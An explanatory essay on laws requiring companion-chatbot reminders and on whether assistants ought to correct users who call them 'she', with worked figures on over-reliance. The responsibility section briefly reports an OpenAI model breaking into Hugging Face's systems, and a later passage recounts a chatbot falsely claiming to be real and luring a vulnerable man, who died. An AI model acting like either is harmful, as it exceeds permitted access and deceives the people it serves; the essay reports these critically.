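SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in which California has no rule requiring repeated reminders for minors. It gives no date for deleting the three-hour reminder, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the next year, but the new notice doesn't start until July 1. After that, few children will reach three hours unless a parent changes the default limit of one hour per session.

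Timed reminders also miss people who use a chatbot often but briefly. In New York, someone who has ten 10-minute conversations with a companion in a day needs to see only one notice, while someone who talks to it for seven hours without stopping would see one at the start, one after three hours and one after six.

These laws don't cover many everyday assistants. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's law excludes stand-alone speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. China's excludes services such as question answering and work assistants if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that only gives Maria train times would probably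 need no reminder under any of these laws, even if she accepted every wrong time it gave her.

The penalties vary too. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports fines of up to $15,000 a day in New York, where only the attorney general can enforce the law. In California, users injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. China's fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health, and regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

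Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, went much further than adding reminders and shut down the personas that users had built, around the day the rules took effect. Just Security describes users mourning personas modeled on dead relatives or partners. The shutdown makes China a poor place to study the effect of reminders, because any change in users' attachment after July could come from losing the personas.

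### Limits on what chatbots say about themselves

New York and California have also passed laws on how chatbots may present themselves to minors. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, companies may not offer minors AI companions that suggest they are human, deceive minors about their "non-sentient nature" or imply a personal relationship. California's SB 1119 will require reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human.

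These laws restrict what the chatbot says, not what the child says. If a 15-year-old writes "you're my friend, can you help with my homework?", a chatbot that replies "you're my friend too" would probably violate New York's law, while one that just helps with the homework probably would not. But Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. A cautious company might therefore have its chatbot reject the word "friend", in case not correcting the child implied agreement.

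A chatbot could also face legal difficulties if it honestly tells a child that its developers don't know whether it is conscious. California's law may allow this answer because it isn't a claim to be conscious. But New York's law seems to assume that AI companions are not sentient, so the answer could count as deceptive there.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in January, would also have banned chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to refer to themselves when talking with minors. Fox Rothschild's list of features that the final version prohibits doesn't include these words. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment with adults, a chatbot's use of "I" had no detectable effect on how human-like it seemed.

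### An assistant that rebuked rude commands

The closest test of correcting users' words is an experiment on politeness, although it pushed people toward personifying language. Prompted by reports that children were speaking to people in the commanding tone they used with assistants, *If You Ask Nicely* (Bonfert, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2018) tested a voice assistant that rebuked impolite commands. The assistant stopped carrying out requests that were too rude, according to the University of Bremen's *Polite interaction with language assistants*.

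According to the summary in *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020), a paper on polite ways to address robots, adults said "please" more often after the rebukes, but they liked the assistant less and saw it as less entitled to politeness. The paper suggests that they probably complied to avoid another annoying rebuke.

So people spoke more politely even though their attitude had become less polite. If Maria switched to "it" after being corrected, that wouldn't show that her view of the assistant had changed either. She might just want it to stop interrupting. She could react more mildly than Bonfert and colleagues' participants did, since the sample correction gives her the train time before commenting on her wording, and it is much more irritating when an assistant withholds an answer until the user rephrases the question.

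If the assistant corrected users until they all said "it", the pronoun would also stop helping researchers identify the more trusting users.

Amazon's experience with children suggests that companies also see the risk of annoying people. *Excuse Me, Robot* reports that Amazon first developed a mode in which Alexa would carry out only requests that included "please". After hearing that this would probably backfire, the company had Alexa praise users for saying "please" and "thank you" instead. A similar approach to pronouns is hard to imagine, because an assistant that thanked Maria for calling it "it" would seem very odd.

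### Whether reminders weaken attachment

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, supports reminders even though he says people know a chatbot is an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says they still start to treat it as if it were human, and argues that a reminder interrupts this process before an emotional attachment develops.

In a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo question whether reminding people that a chatbot isn't human weakens their attachment to it. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee describes their reasoning in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to multiple studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions weren't human and became strongly attached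 anyway. They also argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding in someone tends to make a person feel closer to them, so a reminder that encourages confiding might strengthen the attachment.

Knowing that a chatbot isn't human doesn't prevent attachment, as the woman who called Alexa her "phantom friend" also illustrates. But these observations don't show what a reminder does. If users already know the fact, hearing it again gives them no new reason to confide or hold back. A reminder can have either effect only if it matters that the fact is on the user's mind at that moment. Bores expects the thought to break the spell, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think it may be reassuring. Both are plausible, and the effect may differ between someone enjoying a flirtation and someone about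 to admit something embarrassing.

Experiments on disclosure don't settle this. Shechtman and Horowitz's participants were less sociable when they believed their partner was a program, but they had no good way of knowing what it was except the label. Someone who has downloaded a companion app and named the character already knows it is a program, so a notice every three hours would probably affect them less.

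In University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that a reminder could worsen the distress of someone who has turned to a chatbot out of loneliness, but might do less harm in a less emotional conversation. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. This case shows that a person can be dangerously attached to a chatbot while thinking of it as belonging to another world, but not that a reminder contributed to the death.

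If the risk depends on the conversation, a fixed schedule is a poor way to manage it. New York's three-hour notice could arrive while someone is discussing a bereavement. China's notice goes to people who show signs of excessive dependence, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would worry about most. Some of them may also be the people who most need help to step back, so the notice could be especially helpful or especially harmful to them.

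The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that reminders prevent attachment, but the two researchers aren't calling for an end to reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

Such a study would need more than one comparison group. California's notice to minors combines a reminder to take a break with a statement that the chatbot isn't human. If minors became less attached after seeing it, the break alone might be the reason. Researchers could randomly assign some users to see the full notice, others to see only the reminder to take a break, and others to see no notice. Comparing the first two groups would show what the "not human" statement adds.

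### Reminders and wrong answers

A reminder could make people more careful with a chatbot's answers without changing how attached they are to it. But a notice that appears on a schedule doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so any added caution will probably apply to right and wrong answers alike.

Whether that helps depends on how accurate the assistant is. In the earlier figures, Maria rejected 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.12. Suppose a reminder leads her to reject 50 percent of wrong answers without making her any better at telling them from right ones. Since z(50%) is 0, her new false-alarm rate follows from:

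0 − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.12

The false-alarm rate is then about 13 percent. If the assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, Maria now catches 10 mistakes instead of 6, but she also rejects 10 or 11 right answers instead of 4. Her sound decisions fall from 82 to about 80. If the assistant gets only 40 questions right, her sound decisions rise from 56 to about 65.

Explaining how the system works may be more useful than only reminding users that it is an AI, because a bare reminder gives them much less reason to read an answer closely. Chen and colleagues' video explaining how a language model predicts the next word seemed to help people notice contradictory answers, though not necessarily wrong ones.

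None of the studies described here measured reliance after an assistant corrected a pronoun or a name. A trial could ask people to dictate messages about an assistant's advice, to give them a reason to say "she" or "it". The assistant would correct the word for a random half of those who said "she". For the other half, it would make an equally long comment about something irrelevant, such as the font size, because any interruption might make people more careful. Everyone would then get the same mix of right and wrong advice. If the corrected group said "it" more often but accepted just as much wrong advice, the correction would have changed their wording without reducing their overreliance.

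## Arguments for and against correcting personifying language

No trial has shown whether correcting "she" would make Maria more careful, so people who favor correction have to argue for it on other grounds. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, provide much of their argument by calling for more accurate wording in science, journalism, public debate and everyday speech. They don't ask assistants to correct users, which would need a separate defense.

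### Accurate beliefs

Besides pronouns, Bender and Inie object to saying that a chatbot "told" someone something. They think this oversells what happened, because telling requires understanding and an intention to communicate. They also prefer to say what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills.

In *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026), Inie, Zukerman and Bender suggest replacements for human-like wording. According to Glessmer's summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (2026), they sort this wording into eight categories, including one for names and pronouns. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and "who's right?" becomes "is the machine output correct?" The reworded question is useful even to someone with no false beliefs about AI, because it is about the answer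 rather than who gave it.

Bender and Inie argue that people learn patterns of language from each other, so wording that sounds odd now can become normal. This may be the best reason to have assistants suggest different words. Glessmer hears children on the bus call ChatGPT "chattis". Few of them will read an essay about terminology, but ChatGPT could raise the issue with all of them.

A false belief about a chatbot can also do harm when all the chatbot's answers are correct. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an argument by Marchegiani that such beliefs reduce users' autonomy. People who wrongly think a chatbot has human attributes may apply the rules of human relationships to it, and then act in ways that don't reflect what they really want. For example, someone who wants to go to bed might stay up chatting because leaving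 would seem rude.

One argument against correcting personifying language is that people who use it in ordinary speech aren't making a factual claim. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, points out that people talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and asks whether anyone is fooled. The literary scholar Ted Underwood compares friendly exchanges with bots on the social network Bluesky to *Sesame Street*, which invites viewers to play along without claiming that Big Bird has experiences.

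Bender and Inie's partial answer is that nobody would call a child's plush toy a friend without at least adding "imaginary". Parents do leave the word out, but everyone knows they mean an imaginary friend. A chatbot is a harder case because, unlike a plush toy, it can say that it missed you.

The defense of loose talk also works better for Maria, who isn't selling anything, than for companies. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), argue that terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" have both a narrow technical meaning and a human-like one. A company could advertise an "agent" as if it were a colleague, then claim it meant only the technical sense when a customer complains.

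Much of this disagreement is about whether personifying language changes what people believe. The framing experiments give little support to the idea that a few words change beliefs quickly, and Inie and colleagues themselves found no general preference for products described in human-like terms. But nobody has tested whether using such language for years changes beliefs.

Even if the words do matter, changing the pronoun achieves very little by Bender and Inie's standard, because "It told me 11:40" still contains "told". To satisfy them, Maria would have to say something like "I looked up the train with the assistant, and the output was 11:40". An assistant that corrected only "she" would leave most of the inaccuracy in place, and it would have to interrupt almost every sentence to correct the rest.

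The correction would also come from a system that calls itself "I" and takes turns in a conversation, two of the design choices that Bender and Inie blame for the illusion of a conversation partner. Their argument therefore seems to support changing the product before correcting its users. A related proposal from So, Cheng and Murthy (2026) is for interfaces to use a wider range of metaphors, chosen to make people more aware of the system they are using.

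### Responsibility for the product

A user who says of an assistant "she got the time wrong" may be less likely to think of the company that built it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that talking about AI as if it thinks and decides lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. They work for EPIC, an American privacy organization, and want people to consistently describe these systems as products.

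Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* gives an example from news coverage. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, headlines said OpenAI's models "went rogue". They left out that OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity restrictions and chosen to test it on a machine with a live network connection.

However, none of those headlines used "she", and "it went rogue" would hide OpenAI's choices just as much. To help Maria hold someone responsible, a correction would have to name the company or explain what went wrong, for example by saying that the developer hadn't updated the timetable since March.

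Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) distinguishes everyday conversation, where human-like wording may be harmless, from policy, where it can obscure who has to do what. If a law says "AI makes a decision," it is unclear whether the AI produces a score or acts on it. Brookings recommends keeping "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. That is a good reason to edit a bill, but it has little bearing on how users talk to an assistant.

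### Protecting dependent users

Some users seem to need protection. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of 1,131 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensely. People with fewer offline relationships were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, so loneliness may have come before the chatbot use.

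The case for gently correcting users is strongest when they think they owe the chatbot something. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about mental health and Replika, a companion app. Some users believed the chatbot had needs they were obliged to meet, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts can't show how common this is, but telling such users that they may leave whenever they like could relieve their mistaken sense of obligation.

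Correction could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Someone who has spoken to nobody else all day might write "you're a good friend" and have their wording corrected. The researchers quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee say that even reminders need careful wording and timing. A correction triggered by affectionate words always comes just after the user has expressed affection, which is an especially bad time.

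For most other users, the correction would be condescending. It treats an adult who bought a speaker as if they might not know what it is. It also interrupts the task. Maria asked for a train time and now has to read a remark about grammar. An assistant could reduce these problems by correcting her only once, after giving the answer, and by letting her switch the corrections off. But users who are strongly attached to a chatbot may be the most likely to switch them off.

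Correcting a belief may not reduce dependence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch worries that millions of people will come to think chatbots are conscious because it seems to them that they are talking to one lasting partner. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, argues that people could resist that conclusion and still have the impression of a partner, which might be enough to cause the harm.

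Sometimes the false claim comes from the chatbot. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, recounts the death of a cognitively impaired man who fell on his way to meet a chatbot. It had told him that it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. Correcting the pronouns he used for the chatbot would have been a poor remedy, because the product itself was misleading him.

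### What a correction can honestly claim

An assistant can truthfully say "I'm an AI, not a human" without relying on a theory of consciousness, but "There's nobody here, and I feel nothing" is a much bigger claim. Freire and colleagues think the most defensible working assumption is that existing machines aren't conscious, since there is no independent evidence that they are, but they don't rule out conscious machines in the future. Birch thinks alien forms of consciousness may already be present in language models and that current tests are too immature to tell.

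Researchers disagree about whether an assistant's user has a lasting conversation partner. Birch says there isn't one, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes this. An assistant that told Maria there was no "she" to talk about would be taking a side in an open debate.

This is a problem for badly worded corrections more than for correction in general. English speakers often call a bird "it" without doubting that it can feel pain, so an assistant could ask to be called "it" without saying anything about its inner life. Giving a reason is harder, because "I'm not a human" doesn't explain why Maria shouldn't say "she", which people also use for ships and cats.

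### How many of the right people a correction would reach

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users and 1,000 of them over-rely on it. Suppose 60 percent of those 1,000 use personifying language, compared with 40 percent of the other 9,000. These figures are assumed, since no study has measured either percentage.

If the assistant corrects everyone who personifies it, it reaches 600 people who over-rely on it and 3,600 who don't. Only 14 percent of those corrected over-rely on it, and it misses 400 others who do. Correcting 4,200 users at random would reach about 420 over-reliant users, so selecting them by their words reaches only about 180 more.

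The same result follows from the odds. Before anyone looks at wording, there is one over-reliant user for every nine others. Personifying language is 1.5 times as common among over-reliant users (60 percent against 40):

1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6

That is one over-reliant user for every six others, or 14 percent. To do much better, the assistant needs a sign with a much larger ratio. If, for example, 5 percent of over-reliant users say something like "you know better than me" and only 0.2 percent of the others do, the ratio is 25.

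| Whom the assistant corrects | Users corrected | Over-reliant users among them | Share who over-rely | Over-reliant users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Users who personify it | 4,200 | 600 | 14% | 400 |
| Users who say "you know better than me" | 68 | 50 | 74% | 950 |

Most users who tell an assistant "you know better than me" over-rely on it, but few over-reliant users say this. If a correction made one in ten over-reliant users more careful, correcting everyone who personifies the assistant would help 60 people and needlessly correct 3,600, or 60 for each person helped. Correcting only users who say "you know better than me" would help five people and needlessly correct about four for each person helped.

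These results depend heavily on the assumed percentages. Heavy users might stop using pleasantries, so that only 30 percent of over-reliant users personify the assistant, compared with 40 percent of other users. In that case, fewer than 8 percent of the users it corrects would be over-reliant, a smaller share than if it picked users at random.

"You know better than me" also needs a different reply, because it is a claim about whose judgment is better. The assistant can answer that claim directly: "I sometimes get train times wrong, so the operator's website is a better source."

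### Acting on the reliance itself

An assistant can respond to a doubtful answer or a risky decision no matter what the user calls the assistant. This would reach the 400 over-reliant users who never personify the assistant, as well as Tom on the rare occasions when he accepts a wrong answer. The sample replies below are invented.

| Action | What the assistant might tell Maria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
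| Show uncertainty | "Probably 11:40, but I couldn't find the holiday timetable." | It may sound sure when it is wrong |
| Flag a contradiction | "One page gives 11:40 and another gives 11:15." | Maria still has to find out which is right |
| Suggest a check | "Check the operator's website before you leave." | She may stop noticing advice that appears every time |
| Hand a decision back | "The 11:15 is safer, but the 11:40 gives you longer with your friends. Which matters more?" | It doesn't help when she only needs a fact |

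Evidence that people accept bad advice doesn't depend on how they talk about the system. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles adapted from a test of whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. People were less accurate with faulty advice than with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when its advice led them to a wrong answer, so asking users how sure they are may not reveal much. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like cues contributed.

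Warnings about answers have limits too. Freire and colleagues point out that a chatbot's stated confidence isn't a calibrated estimate, so answers it calls 90 percent certain may be right much less often. A link doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked page. On the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, a researcher questions whether the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people from treating a chatbot like a person.

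How users respond to a warning matters as much as its accuracy. In the earlier example, Maria asked 100 questions, the assistant got 80 right, and she made 82 sound decisions. Suppose the assistant now flags 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones, and that Maria judges flagged answers as well as she judges the others. If she rejects half of the flagged answers she would otherwise have accepted, she avoids about four mistakes but also rejects about four right answers, so she gains almost nothing. If she instead looks up half of the flagged answers and always finds the truth, her sound decisions rise to about 86, but she has to do ten searches.

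It is important to offer a check along with the warning, because many people in Chen and colleagues' experiment seemed to notice contradictions and agreed anyway. A warning alone would probably have done little for them.

Developers can also address the belief without commenting on users' words. According to Freire and colleagues, Birch suggests a short introduction before long-term use, regular prompts to edit the chatbot's personality (as players do with video game characters), and moments when the chatbot steps out of its role. Editing a personality trait may show users more convincingly than a note about pronouns that a company built the character. The blogger at Meditations on Digital Minds thinks such measures might help "on the margin".

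### Children

Correcting a young child is less condescending than correcting Maria, because a child may not know whether a smart speaker can think. But a child who says "she" may be copying a parent, and changing the word won't explain how the speaker works. A better time to explain is when the child asks whether Alexa will be sad if they turn it off. Teachers can also choose their own words carefully. Ruiz and Glazer, whose advice Freire and colleagues discuss, suggest telling students that "the output contained an error" instead of calling it a hallucination.

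Teenagers may know that a companion is a program, but *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes why it appeals to them anyway. It is available when parents aren't, and they can get support without first asking permission or telling an adult about the problem. Some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or spending time on offline relationships. The chatbot would address that guilt by saying "You don't need to stay for me," but not by asking to be called "it." Freire and colleagues caution that there is little long-term research on how companion chatbots affect adolescents.

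### People in crisis

A person who writes "you're the only one I can talk to" while thinking about suicide needs a safe reply and help reaching someone. Companion apps often fail to provide these, and that failure matters far more than the user's choice of words. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

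Delusions are a partial exception. Dohnány and colleagues warn that chatbots may pose greater risks to people whose mental health conditions affect how they revise beliefs or distinguish what is real. If a user says that the chatbot is alive and sending them secret messages, it shouldn't agree. But it should address the belief about the messages rather than the user's pronoun for it, since users without delusions may also call a chatbot "she".

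### Role-play

Someone writing a story with a chatbot knows it is fiction, so correcting "captain" to "computer program" would spoil the story without telling them anything new. Birch suggests that chatbots step out of character from time to time. This would also interrupt the story, but it would help a user who had forgotten it was fiction. An assistant could wait for signs that the story is affecting decisions outside it, such as a user asking for the captain's address and booking a train there. It should then drop the role and say plainly that there is nobody to meet.

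### High-stakes advice

Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take faces the same danger whether they call the assistant "she" or "it". The assistant should give its source, say what it doesn't know, such as the person's other medicines, and send them to a pharmacist when the answer depends on that missing information. Brookings suggests that reducing human-like cues may limit overreliance in areas like mental health, employment and public benefits. Freire and colleagues argue that a feature that makes a low-stakes product easier to use may be risky in medicine. Both proposals would change how the assistant presents itself and leave patients free to call it what they like.

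### Values and missing evidence

Some of the disagreement would remain even if researchers ran every experiment proposed so far. People who think a false belief is worth correcting for its own sake could favor correction even if it had no effect on reliance. Others could oppose correction even if it reduced reliance, because they think a company should not tell adults how to describe their own friendships. How much an assistant should say about consciousness while the question remains open is also partly a matter of values, since people disagree about whether it is worse to encourage a false belief or to deny a true one.

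Other choices depend on facts that researchers haven't yet established, such as whether over-reliant users personify their assistants more often and, if so, by how much. Researchers also don't know whether a correction makes anyone check more answers, whether it hurts lonely users, or whether years of calling an assistant "she" change what a person believes about it.

Before deciding whether to correct personifying language, a developer would need to judge how many people it is worth correcting needlessly to help one. The developer would also need to know the actual number, which could be 6 or 6,000.
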